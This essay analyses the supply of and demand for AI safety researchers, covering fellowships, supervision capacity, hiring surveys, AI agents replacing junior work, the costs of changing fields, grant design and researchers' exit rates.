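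The calculation assumes that every graduate wants to be a professor, as a writer in Discover objected. If only half of the 7.8 compete, their chance rises to about 26%, so an R0 well above 1 need not mean that universities train too many people. Graduates' chances also rise if the number of posts grows. If professorships double during one career, each professor has two successors. Actual outcomes are mostly better than 12.8%. Five to six years after the doctorate, 14% of biology graduates have a post that can lead to a permanent professorship, compared with 21% in physics and 23% in chemistry, according to *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record*. Reithmeier, O'Leary and colleagues (2019), in *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto*, found 26% across all subjects.

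Alignment fellowships can train researchers much faster than doctoral programmes. A mentor who took two fellows in each of the three rounds that MATS now runs every year would train as many people in about 16 months as an engineering professor does in a career. Alignment is growing, so more than one of her fellows should find work, but the field would have to grow very quickly to employ them all.

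### The biomedical postdocs

When a field expands its training and then stops growing, many researchers with doctorates can end up in temporary training posts, known as postdocs. This happened in American biomedicine. The NIH's budget doubled rapidly in the years up to 2003, and by 2014 the country had more than 40,000 biomedical postdocs.

Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014), in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, explain how NIH money produced more trainees than jobs. Students and postdocs do most of the work in American laboratories, and research grants pay most of their wages. A laboratory that wins a grant therefore takes on more trainees, whether or not there will be jobs for them when they finish. After 2003 the NIH budget stopped growing, and by 2014 it bought at least 25% less than at its peak, but the people already in training kept graduating.

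Many of them stayed longer in training posts. The average scientist was 37 when they got their first tenure-track job and almost 42 when they won their first NIH grant. New investigators waited four to five years for federal money, compared with one year in 1980. These delays have other causes too, and Alberts and colleagues date the first strains to around 1990, before the doubling. Their article is an argument by four senior scientists and doesn't test the effects of the doubling, though labour economists had been calling the biomedical pipeline broken for two decades.

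Alberts and colleagues say the shortage of jobs didn't drive students away, partly because many applicants came from countries where prospects were worse and partly because the work is so appealing. German lawyers seem to have responded more, though slowly. They start preparing for a professorship about eight years before they can apply for one, and *The Hog Cycle of Law Professors* shows that fewer people qualified when many had qualified eight years earlier. A fellowship takes only months, so alignment programmes could notice a glut and shrink much sooner. But alignment appeals to people who think the work matters enormously, and they may keep applying long after their chances of getting a job have become very poor.

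Alberts and colleagues wanted laboratories to hire more staff scientists, who have permanent posts and can train newcomers, look after equipment and run projects. They also wanted postdocs' pay to rise gradually to the same level, so that laboratories would no longer save money by choosing trainees. Donors to alignment face a similar choice. A ten-week place at MATS costs about $30,000 in stipend and computing, so a donor with $150,000 could fund five places, which help people compete for jobs, or create one job by paying a salary for a year.

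### Openings in a growing field

Vacancies arise when people leave and when employers add posts, which is how *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* models the hiring of American professors. For any field:

openings per year = people in post × (growth rate + exit rate)

German universities had 49,293 professors in 2020, according to *Sure you are ready?*, and about 2.6% retire each year. If the number of professors stays constant, there are roughly 1,280 vacancies a year for 30,000 new doctorates. Perhaps a third of these graduates want to become professors, and about one in eight of that third could succeed.

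A junior researcher also needs a supervisor, which sets a second limit:

newcomers per year = seniors × newcomers each can supervise

This version assumes that people need close supervision for one year. If they need it for two, the limit halves. Universities seem to have many more juniors per senior, but most of those juniors stay for years. In *There are alternatives*, a typical German institute with six professors employs 52 people, about 29 of whom have no doctorate. That is nearly five per professor, but if a doctoral student stays for six years, each professor takes on less than one new student a year.

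The two limits pull in opposite directions. Fast growth creates openings, but it also means that few people have been around long enough to supervise anyone. If everyone enters as a beginner and takes four years to become a supervisor, the senior share of a steadily growing field is:

senior share = ((1 − exit rate) / (1 + growth rate))⁴

According to the latest count, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025 at some 115 organisations, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. An earlier estimate for 2022 was 400, which implies growth of 40% a year, although some of the increase probably reflects a longer list of organisations. The trend for technical research alone is 21% a year. The table shows how many newcomers a field of 1,100 could take if 10% of people left each year and each senior could supervise two newcomers.

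| Growth per year | Openings | Seniors | Newcomers they can supervise | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 330 | 348 | 696 | Openings |
| 30% | 440 | 253 | 506 | Openings |
| 40% | 550 | 188 | 376 | Supervisors |
| 60% | 770 | 110 | 220 | Supervisors |

The field can take the most newcomers, about 470 a year, at a steady growth rate of about 33%. It would have too few posts to take more if it grew more slowly, and too few supervisors if it grew faster. If each senior could supervise three people, the maximum would be about 550.

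In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026. Only about a fifth of them could start work in the field that year. At a growth rate of 40%, newcomers could not fill about 170 of the remaining openings because nobody could supervise them. Employers could offer those jobs only to people who need little supervision, so a field can have unfilled posts and unemployed fellows at the same time.

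The count of 1,100 is probably too low, although it includes some people at broad policy institutes who mostly work on other things. It leaves out many academics and Chinese groups. It also lists only 85 technical researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, while a rough estimate from March 2026 found about 370 safety staff at four AI companies. If the real figure were 2,200, the maximum would double to about 940, still less than half the number of fellows.

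### How many fellows need a job

Not every fellow is looking for a job, and some appear in the total more than once. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships. He found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done another one afterwards. The true shares may be higher, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

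The middle of Zurek's range is 2,250 fellows, or about 2,000 without the 11% who go straight to another fellowship. If 30% of these have a post to return to, a guess based on ARENA's summer survey, 1,400 remain. If a quarter of those go back to finish a degree, about 1,050 people are competing for at most 470 places. Everyone looking for a place could find one only if almost four-fifths of all fellows were not looking.

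Clay's finding that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety seems to contradict all this, but it is weak evidence about the prospects of fellows finishing in 2026. At that rate, 2,250 fellows would mean 1,800 people working in AI safety from one year alone, more than the whole field in the latest count. Clay judged by eye who was working in AI safety and calls the result a rough indication. His alumni also came from years when programmes were much smaller, and the 2026 fellows alone would outnumber his entire sample by more than three to one. Zurek gives no breakdown of her total, which would be too high if it included many part-time programmes for beginners.

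The exact ratio is uncertain, but another 500 fellowship places would probably add few researchers unless the number of posts or supervisors also increased.

### What employers look for

Employers' explanations largely match the model. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, the non-profit that runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many said that even when they had money to hire juniors, they had too few senior people to supervise them, so they looked for people who could work alone almost from the first day. A few larger organisations had supervisors to spare but could not get approval for more staff.

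Employers who can't supervise much have little room for hiring mistakes. The interviewees most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate and strong references from researchers whose judgement they knew. Ordinary academic references meant little to them because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. If a mentor rated 20 fellows on the same scale, employers could compare them, provided that the mentor was willing to give some of them low marks.

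Three months was often too short for employers to judge independence. Someone whose mentor checks the work every day and corrects every mistake may finish with the same paper as someone who worked independently, and the difference shows only when the mentor steps back. MATS's extensions give employers longer to see this, and OpenAI's pilot fellowship runs for nearly five months, from September 2026 to February 2027. Some interviewees instead wanted a four-week trial inside the hiring organisation, which could then assess four or five times as many people, though the candidates would produce less research. A team can learn a lot in four weeks about an engineer it needs for a known project, but probably not about someone it wants to choose the next project.

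MATS chose the organisations and stands to benefit from the finding that employers value fellowships, and Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions. Still, BlueDot heard much the same, and it also reports in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that employers will accept a strong record from outside the field because so few people have five years of experience within it.

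AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected every role that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Of the 69 roles, 6% were open to people early in their careers and 46% had a senior title, such as director or chief of staff. A role counted as early-career if its title included a word like "intern" or "junior", or if it asked for no more than two years' experience.

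Six per cent of 69 is only four roles, so if one organisation had advertised four more internships, that number would have doubled. About half of the titles did not indicate seniority, and some of those jobs may suit a newcomer. Only 11 advertisements specified a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. The eight organisations were included only because their hiring systems had a public feed.

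The count is better evidence about the chances of a stranger who applies through a website than about all junior hiring. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that the true picture is, if anything, worse for beginners than the count suggests, because employers fill many senior posts without advertising them. But employers fill junior posts that way too, and many fellows probably get in through a direct offer from their mentor.

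In a more encouraging survey, 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations in 2025 what they needed. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that several thought one to three years of relevant experience, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough for roles outside technical research. They were asked what could suffice, not whom they had hired, so someone with two years of experience might be acceptable and still lose to someone with eight.

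### Managers and generalists

The 38 leaders' worst shortages were outside research: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. Zurek also found that organisations struggle to hire senior operations staff, people to run programmes, and grantmakers, who decide which projects a foundation should pay for. Between 30 and 60 grantmakers worldwide handle hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and some say they miss good projects because they lack time to look at them.

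In the model, a head of operations or a research manager could add more researchers than another researcher would. A head of operations who takes over recruitment, contracts and payroll may allow an organisation to hire five more people, which raises the growth rate. If research managers helped each of 188 senior researchers supervise three newcomers instead of two, there would be room for 188 more newcomers a year, although at MATS managers freed very little of mentors' time.

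Employers struggle to fill management and generalist posts even though many people apply. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and similar posts have stayed empty for months. Employers usually want both professional experience and a good knowledge of AI safety, but Zurek says that most candidates have only one. Training also favours researchers. By one count in 2025, only three of more than 20 full-time fellowships were for people in other roles. MATS has since added a track for founders and aspiring field-builders.

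Some hiring managers doubt that recruiting managers from outside will solve the shortage, because they find it easier to teach a technical person to lead than to teach a professional manager enough to set research priorities. This argument is good for research managers but weaker for heads of finance. Generalists are probably scarcer than junior researchers, but nobody has measured by how much. Zurek's evidence on operations came partly from five unpublished interviews, and the evidence on leadership was mostly anecdotal.

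### The case for more entrants

Even if the number of jobs were fixed, employers might do better work with more people to choose from. Suppose they hire 400 people, first from a pool of 1,000 candidates and then from a pool of 2,000. If research ability follows a bell curve and employers' assessments have a correlation of 0.5 with it, the average hire would be 0.48 standard deviations above the average candidate in the first case and 0.70 in the second, or at about the 68th and 76th percentiles of candidates.

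This would be valuable in a field where a few people's ideas matter a lot. But it requires the second thousand candidates to be as good as the first, and programmes that expand usually have to accept lower-ranked applicants. The larger intake also means that 1,600 people train without getting a job, instead of 600. Some will use what they learned elsewhere, including to make AI more powerful. Clay estimated in an earlier analysis that about 30 alumni (4.5%) worked at the leading AI companies but not on their safety teams.

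New entrants could also create jobs. Apollo Research grew out of MATS, and MATS reports that 10% of its early alumni have founded AI safety organisations. If 1% of 2,250 fellows founded organisations that soon employed five people each, they would add about 110 jobs. At that 10% rate, they would found 225 organisations a year. This is hard to believe, because Zurek guesses that the field starts a few dozen a year at most and that many fail. She found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders.

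A new organisation also needs supervisors. If its founder used to supervise two people elsewhere, the organisation may at first only move those two positions without adding any. Founding an organisation helps most when the founder was not supervising anyone before, or when donors had money for a line of research that no existing organisation wanted to pursue.

The best reason to keep hiring beginners is that some of them become supervisors. A field that hires only experienced people this year will have fewer senior researchers in four years, unless it can recruit them from other careers. This is an argument for more junior posts rather than just more training, because people who return to their old jobs after training don't become supervisors in the field.

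### AI agents and junior work

The model treats a senior's need for junior staff as fixed, but AI agents are changing that need. The employers Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose problems, judge results, deal with other people and direct AI systems. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that agents were starting to build whole features alone.

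Teichman's categories of researcher include iterators, who quickly run experiments within an established line of research, and connectors, who come up with new lines. Most employers wanted iterators at the time, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked whether a similar 2024 report had predicted hiring needs correctly, Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked, though he thought its categories had held up.

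Agents seem to help experienced people more. Interviewees said senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell it what to fix, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, found that people made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Experts may also bring it tasks that suit long instructions, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

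Reproducing a published result is a typical first task for a junior researcher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives a paper's code and data and must rerun everything. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum 15 months later. A mentor who once gave a newcomer a month to reproduce a result can now assign the task to an agent.

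In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own research and development Claude leads. The figure was 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news story, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July internal records and sorted them into types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model then rated how much of it AI did. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

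Claude, as Anthropic's own model, is not an ideal judge of its own contribution. The percentage could also jump after only a small change in the work, if Claude moved from just below the threshold for leading to just above it on many tasks. And the estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, not just alignment. But only an enormous error could account for the whole rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

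AI agents could loosen the supervision limit or tighten it. A newcomer whose code fails at midnight can ask an agent why, which saves her mentor an hour the next day. But her mentor may also find that directing four agents produces more research than teaching one person. Supervising a junior would then reduce the mentor's own research output, which it didn't do when the junior ran the experiments.

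### Learning judgement without junior tasks

Researchers have traditionally developed judgement by doing tasks that required little of it. Someone who spends six weeks reproducing a paper learns which details matter, how results go wrong and what a suspicious graph looks like. If an AI agent reproduces the paper in an afternoon, the newcomer gets the result without that experience. Employers would then be asking for judgement while removing the work that used to teach it.

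Fellows could also develop judgement faster when experiments take less time and effort. A fellow who used to test two ideas in ten weeks might now test twenty, and find out each time whether she chose well. She would get little practice if she merely asked the agent what to try next. To learn from the experiments, she would have to commit to a prediction before seeing each result. She might write down what she expects and why, let the agent run the experiment, and then go through the surprises with her mentor.

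Checking an agent's work could be another way to learn, but it is hard for someone who has never done the work. To find out how much manual experience people need, a programme could randomly assign half of its fellows to reproduce their first paper by hand and the other half to use agents from the start. Near the end, everyone would review the same experiment, in which the staff had hidden ten mistakes. If both groups found about the same number, the weeks of manual work would be hard to justify.

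Judgement may also stop being scarce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at a difficult point in a real project. Claude's choice held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research agenda, but it is a large part of what newcomers hope to learn from their mentors.

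No single employer has much reason to solve this problem. An organisation that spends two years training a junior researcher may lose her to a company that pays more, so it makes sense for each organisation to hire people trained elsewhere. Donors care about the whole field and could pay for junior posts, including the share of a senior researcher's salary that covers supervision. They could tie the money to a mentor with time to spare rather than to a fellowship with more good applicants than places. Such a post would cost several times as much as a ten-week fellowship, but the researcher would have a job, a supervisor and time to learn.

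## Experienced researchers who move into alignment

A professor of machine learning or an engineer with fifteen years in computer security can skip most of the stages described so far. They already know how to run a project, and some could soon supervise others, which matters in a field short of supervisors. But they have more to lose than a student does, both in salary and in expertise and reputation that may count for much less in a new subject.

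### The pivot penalty

In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, a working paper that led to a 2025 article in Nature, Hill and colleagues compared scientists' new work with their own earlier work. The further scientists moved from their earlier research, the less impact the new research had, a pattern Hill and colleagues call the pivot penalty. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the paper had neglected the benefits of changing direction. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the pattern. For example, if recognition takes longer to arrive in a new field, the delay would look like a loss in early citation counts.

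Scientists also change subject for reasons that affect their later success. A scientist whose line of research has stopped producing results is more likely to move than one whose recent papers did well, and her impact would probably have fallen even if she had stayed. The penalty for someone who leaves good work because of a grant could therefore be larger or smaller than the average.

The reviewer questioned measuring distance by journal rather than by field, which is a particular problem in alignment. A paper on image recognition and a paper on whether a chatbot deceives its users can appear at the same machine-learning conference, so a researcher's move from one topic to the other would look short. A move from publishing in journals to posting on LessWrong might not show up at all.

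There is also evidence that outsiders can do very well. *Toward a more scientific science* (2018) reports that after a star scientist dies early, other people publish more in the star's field, and these additional papers are disproportionately likely to be highly cited and to come from scientists who had not worked in it before. This suggests that established researchers had been keeping newcomers out, perhaps by controlling money or discouraging competition. The newcomers chose when to enter the field, so the result doesn't show that outsiders do well whenever they arrive. Alignment has fewer established researchers to keep anyone out, and a newcomer can publish on its web forums without persuading a journal editor.

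Donors should also worry less about the penalty than the researchers do. Suppose a security researcher's work has an impact of 10 on some scale, and a tenth of that helps make AI safe. If she moves into alignment and her impact halves to 5, all of it on alignment, she contributes five times as much to alignment as before. The loss of standing helps explain why people like her hesitate, but it is less of a reason not to recruit them.

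### The price of a change of direction

Money might make up for what a scientist loses by changing fields. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much it takes, using NIH data. Most NIH applicants choose their own subjects, but the agency also sets money aside for subjects it chooses, such as new technology for studying the microbes in the human body. For each of these subjects, Myers looked at which of roughly 140,000 scientists applied and how close the subject was to each scientist's earlier papers.

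He measured closeness with an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine uses to suggest related articles:

similarity of two documents = sum over all topics of (weight in one × weight in the other)

weight of a topic = emphasis on it in the document × √(1 / how common the topic is)

Both weights include the square root, so a shared topic counts ten times as much if it is ten times as rare. Two papers that both discuss dengue vaccines therefore have much more in common than two that both mention cells.

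An elasticity is a measure of how strongly one thing responds to another. Here it is the distance scientists will move for a given increase in funding:

elasticity = effect of money on the chance of applying / effect of similarity on the chance of applying

The average scientist had about a 5.5 in 10,000 chance of answering any one call. In one version of Myers's calculation, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity added 17.5 to that figure, while the same increase in the money on offer added 4.1, so similarity mattered more than four times as much as money. Other ways of measuring similarity put the ratio between 3.2 and 5.6. These estimates account for the extra competition that generous calls attract. Without that correction, money appears to matter even less, because the competition deters applicants.

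Myers concludes that getting a scientist to move one standard deviation further from earlier work takes a fourfold increase in funding. The abstract of an early version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small step. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. For this virologist, one standard deviation is the difference between a close next project, a dengue vaccine, and an average one, a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Both projects would still use rhesus monkeys.

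The effect of distance is also uneven. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call for proposals therefore mostly attracts the few people who were nearly doing the work already.

Myers also estimated what the grants produced, and found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue it. Before the competitions, applicants who answered calls for targeted research had published an average of 17.3 papers as first or last author, compared with 17.5 for other applicants. Afterwards, the averages were 10.3 and 9.0.

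Persuading researchers to move into alignment would probably cost less. Biomedical scientists who change subject may need new equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000, while a machine-learning researcher can keep using the same computers. The NIH also tends to issue calls on subjects that scientists have neglected, perhaps because they find them dull. If so, part of the $1 million compensates scientists for doing work that interests them less, and someone already very worried about AI would need much less. The money was also for running a laboratory, so we can't infer from it what salary would persuade an engineer to leave a technology company.

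### Bigger grants or longer ones

Funders can also vary how long a grant lasts. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at 150 large American universities to imagine receiving a grant they could spend on any research. The grant's size and length varied at random, and the professors chose from five options how it would change their work, including taking more risks, working faster and pursuing projects less related to their current ones.

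Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. An untenured researcher with a five-year grant still has to impress a tenure committee, so the extra years don't provide much security. Larger grants made people more likely to expand existing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to try something unrelated. But changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30%, about as much as a funder realistically might, changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

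The professors also cared much more about money than time. Myers and Tham describe the value of a grant with this formula, where the exponents come from the professors' answers:

value = constant × amount^0.8 × duration^0.2

Doubling the money raises the value by 74%, while spreading the same money over twice as long raises it by 15%. The average professor would give up about $50,000 for one more year.

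These answers were about hypothetical money, and people may behave differently once they have hired someone to start a new project. Myers and Tham point to real grants with larger apparent effects. Biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute get more money for longer, with fewer constraints, and they change direction more often than comparable scientists with NIH grants. But the institute picks its scientists carefully, and its grants differ from the NIH's in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference matters. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than what recipients do once they have it.

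### Near and distant fields

Together, these findings predict that it will cost least to recruit alignment researchers from neighbouring fields. A researcher who has tried to fool image classifiers can use many of the same methods to try to fool language models. Security specialists know how to look for failures that an opponent would exploit, and statisticians know how to tell whether a test of a model measures what it is supposed to. For these people, a first alignment project may be no further from their past work than a new vaccine is from a virologist's. A virologist who moved into alignment would be making a much larger change than most of those Myers studied.

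The prices also suggest that a funder can't create interest with money alone. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. At Myers's price, that budget would persuade about 150 biomedical scientists to take one small step each for a year. A six-month grant of $50,000 will probably change little for an established scientist who is happy where she is, but it could make a large difference to one who has wanted to move for years.

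But distance may matter less in a field this young. Somebody who moves into organic chemistry competes with people who have known the subject for thirty years. In alignment, the most experienced people studying AI agents have worked with them for only a few years, and some of what they learned about earlier models is already out of date. AI agents can also help newcomers catch up faster.

General research skill also seems to carry over. Scores for research and mathematics helped predict which applicants MATS mentors ranked, but scores for machine-learning engineering did not improve the prediction. If years of machine-learning engineering experience were indispensable, the mentors would presumably have looked for them.

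Fast change makes alignment easier to learn, but a professor who moves into it still loses the co-authors who know her work and the students who came to her department because of it. Fast change also means that a method she learns this year may be obsolete in two. Researchers who are skilled at asking good questions and designing fair tests probably lose the least by moving, because those skills remain useful when the models change. Specialists in one technique have a stronger reason to stay in their current field.

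### A party, a workshop and a prize

An alternative to paying a few people to move into alignment is to nudge many people slightly towards it. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, estimated what this achieves. It compared three programmes the centre had run for professionals at leading machine-learning conferences: an evening social, a workshop with prizes for papers, and a competition to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model.

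It measured the benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity. The work must also be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. More relevant work counts for more, and so does work by more senior people. The centre counted a professor as 10 scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one, so a professor was worth 100 engineers. For each participant, the formula was:

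QARYs = seniority × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI) dt

The integral covers the next 60 years. The benefit of a programme is the number of participants multiplied by the difference between each participant's QARYs with and without it. In the centre's simplest example, 100 researchers attend a programme costing $100,000, and each becomes 1% likely to work on robustness for 60 years instead of something irrelevant. Each then adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, for a total of 60, or 600 per $1 million.

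The estimates for the real programmes are easier to understand as a multiplication. The centre published its results at each stage of the calculation, which makes it possible to work back to the average value of each factor:

| | Social | Workshop | Trojan prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5,200 | $110,000 | $65,000 |
| Participants | 300 | 570 | 200 |
| Seniority | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Gain in relevance | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
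| Effective years | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| QARYs | 150 | 360 | 26 |
| QARYs per $1 million | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

Sixty years become about four mainly because the centre valued research 20% less for each year of delay, arguing that early researchers disproportionately influence a growing field's direction. This discount greatly reduces all the totals but hardly affects the ranking, because it applies almost equally to the three programmes.

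The social ranked first because it cost only about $15 a head. The prize ranked last partly because it attracted many engineers, who counted for little in the estimate. But the most important and least certain number is the gain in relevance. On the centre's scale, trojan research scored 10 and work of no use to safety scored 0, so a gain of 0.05 equals moving 0.5% of the participants' research from useless topics to trojans. For 300 people at a social, that means one or two of them changing subject completely for the rest of their careers. If no one's research shifted at all, the benefit was zero. The estimate also credits the average attendee with half a QARY, and the centre counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes as an attendee.

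The centre took these gains from practitioners' guesses, adjusted them for consistency, and said this was not a robust way to estimate something so important. It acknowledged that the result could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views of relevance. It illustrated the effect of topic with a hypothetical, cheaper prize for research on stopping AI systems from seeking power, a topic it rated at 100 instead of 10. The benefit per $1 million rose from 390 QARYs to 9,900, moving the prize from well below the workshop to well above it. As in the attempt to rank YouTube channels, the order depended largely on a judgement about what matters.

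The comparison with paying researchers directly is also less favourable to events than it looks. The centre estimated that spending $500,000 on one very able scientist for a year would produce 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million. This assumes that the scientist goes back to work that produces no QARYs when the money runs out. If she stayed in the field afterwards and had the same four effective years as everyone else, she would produce around 420 QARYs, or about 840 per $1 million, twice the figure for the trojan prize. The value of a grant therefore depends heavily on whether the researcher stays in the field after it ends.

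The centre recommended checking its estimates by comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group. This would be hard for a single event. If 5% of similar researchers would take up safety work anyway and the event raised this by 0.7 percentage points, a reliable test would need about 15,000 people in each group. It would be more practical to find the few participants who changed subject and look closely at why, although their own explanations may overstate or understate the event's effect.

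### Grants for changing career

A career-transition grant, such as BlueDot's, supports someone who wants to leave a job or a line of research and spend time on alignment. Marius Hobbhahn's account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* illustrates how such money can help. He had taken a master's degree and started a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety research. In 2022 he began doing safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for reducing catastrophic risks. He then paused his doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and started Apollo Research.

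Hobbhahn already wanted to do the work, but he held back because he wasn't sure it was financially responsible and worried about giving up a stable career. With the grant, he recalls, "there was no excuse anymore". He was also encouraged that someone thought he was good enough to bet money on. This fits Myers and Tham's conclusion, since the grant removed an obstacle for someone who was already keen. But he was a doctoral student in a neighbouring field, with no professorship or large salary to lose, and he is one of the successes that the essay's author picked out.

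Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of influences provides only weak evidence about grants in general. Of the 329 respondents, 14 named the foundation itself as an influence, but some of them may have meant a job there or its support for an organisation.

A funder's main risk is paying people who would have moved anyway. Suppose it gives 100 people $100,000 each, and two years later 60 of them are doing alignment research. If 20 would have been doing it without the money, each additional researcher cost $250,000. If 45 would have, each additional researcher cost about $670,000. Applicants with savings and a job offer in the field are the most likely to succeed and the least likely to need a grant. A funder could ask applicants what they'll do if it turns them down, and later check whether the rejected applicants did it.

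Established people probably need different offers depending on what they would lose by moving. A highly paid engineer may worry less about six months without pay than about having no job afterwards. A four-month fellowship doesn't solve that problem, but a firm offer of a post after a successful trial might. A tenured professor has a job to go back to, and longer funding is most likely to encourage her to take risks. Three or four years of funding would also let her take on a doctoral student in alignment, who would still be working on the subject after a shorter grant would have run out.

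Small grants are better suited to the stage before that. The professors in Myers and Tham's survey were more likely to try something unrelated when the hypothetical grant was small, and Hobbhahn began with work on the side. A few months' pay for an assistant or some computing time would let a statistician try one alignment project with someone in the field without leaving her current work. She would lose little if it went badly, and the funder would see her work before deciding whether to pay for a larger move.

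## Why researchers leave, and when

A field gains little from recruiting people who leave within a year or two. Losing someone after four years may hurt alignment even more, because researchers can start supervising others at about that point. Alignment is too young for a reliable estimate of its exit rate, the share of people still in the field who leave in a given year. But researchers who study careers have followed scientists in older fields for decades, and they know roughly when scientists leave and something about why.

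### Reading a survival curve

Kwiek and Szymula used publication records from 38 countries to follow 142,776 scientists who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010. They plotted the results as survival curves. A survival curve starts at 100% and falls as people leave, so its height at year ten is the share still publishing after ten years. Each point comes from multiplying together the yearly chances of staying. Of the scientists who started in 2000, 95.3% got through the first year, 92.4% of those got through the second, and 92.0% of those got through the third:

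share still publishing after three years = 0.953 × 0.924 × 0.920 ≈ 81%

The curve also gives the average exit rate over any period:

yearly exit rate = 1 − (share at the end / share at the start)^(1 / number of years)

| Group and period | Share still publishing | Average yearly exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Started in 2000, years 1 to 5 | 100% to 70% | 6.9% |
| Started in 2000, years 6 to 10 | 70% to 52% | 5.8% |
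| Started in 2000, years 11 to 19 | 52% to 32% | 5.2% |
| Started in 2010, years 1 to 5 | 100% to 64% | 8.7% |
| Started in 2010, years 6 to 9 | 64% to 42% | 9.9% |

About a third of the older group stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten, according to Kwiek and Szymula's rounded figures. That would mean about 8% of those remaining left each year in the first five years and about 6% in the next five. In the younger group, 58.6% of the women and 57.6% of the men had stopped publishing within nine years, compared with 45% of the older group.

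The last few years of each curve probably exaggerate the losses. Anyone who published nothing from 2019 to 2022 counted as having left, including people who were only taking a long break. In the older group, the exit rate fell to 4.5% in year 12 and then climbed to 7.2% in year 19, which was 2019. The younger group's rate also peaked in 2019, at 10.7%. But this exaggeration can't explain the whole difference between the groups, since the younger group's exit rate was already 9.2% in year five, compared with 6.7% for the older group.

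Women in the older group left sooner than men. After 19 years, 29% of the women were still publishing, compared with 34% of the men. Computer science and physics had no such gap in either group. Retention also differs a good deal by field. Kwiek and Szymula report in *Leaving Science* that 48% of women in agricultural and biological sciences were still publishing after 15 years, but only 28% of those in immunology and microbiology.

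Countries differ even more. Ten years after their first publication, 42% of women in medicine in Germany were still publishing, compared with 72% in Portugal. The gap probably comes more from differences in who publishes in the first place and in what jobs are available afterwards than from how much women like research.

### Leaving academia and leaving research

A scientist who stops publishing may still be doing research. *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience* asked 781 people with doctorates about their current jobs. About half (51%) had research posts in academia, and another 17% did research elsewhere. Anyone who counted only the academics would conclude that 49% had left research, when the true figure was 32%. (It would be 36% with the 52 people whom the study dropped because they worked outside science.)

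Employment records avoid this problem but have others. According to *Race, Gender, and Faculty Retention in Academic Medicine*, about 76% of faculty at American medical schools still worked in academic medicine three years after their first appointment, and 45% to 49% did after ten. These rates look much like those for publishing scientists. However, most of these faculty worked in clinical departments, and a doctor who leaves for private practice may never have done much research.

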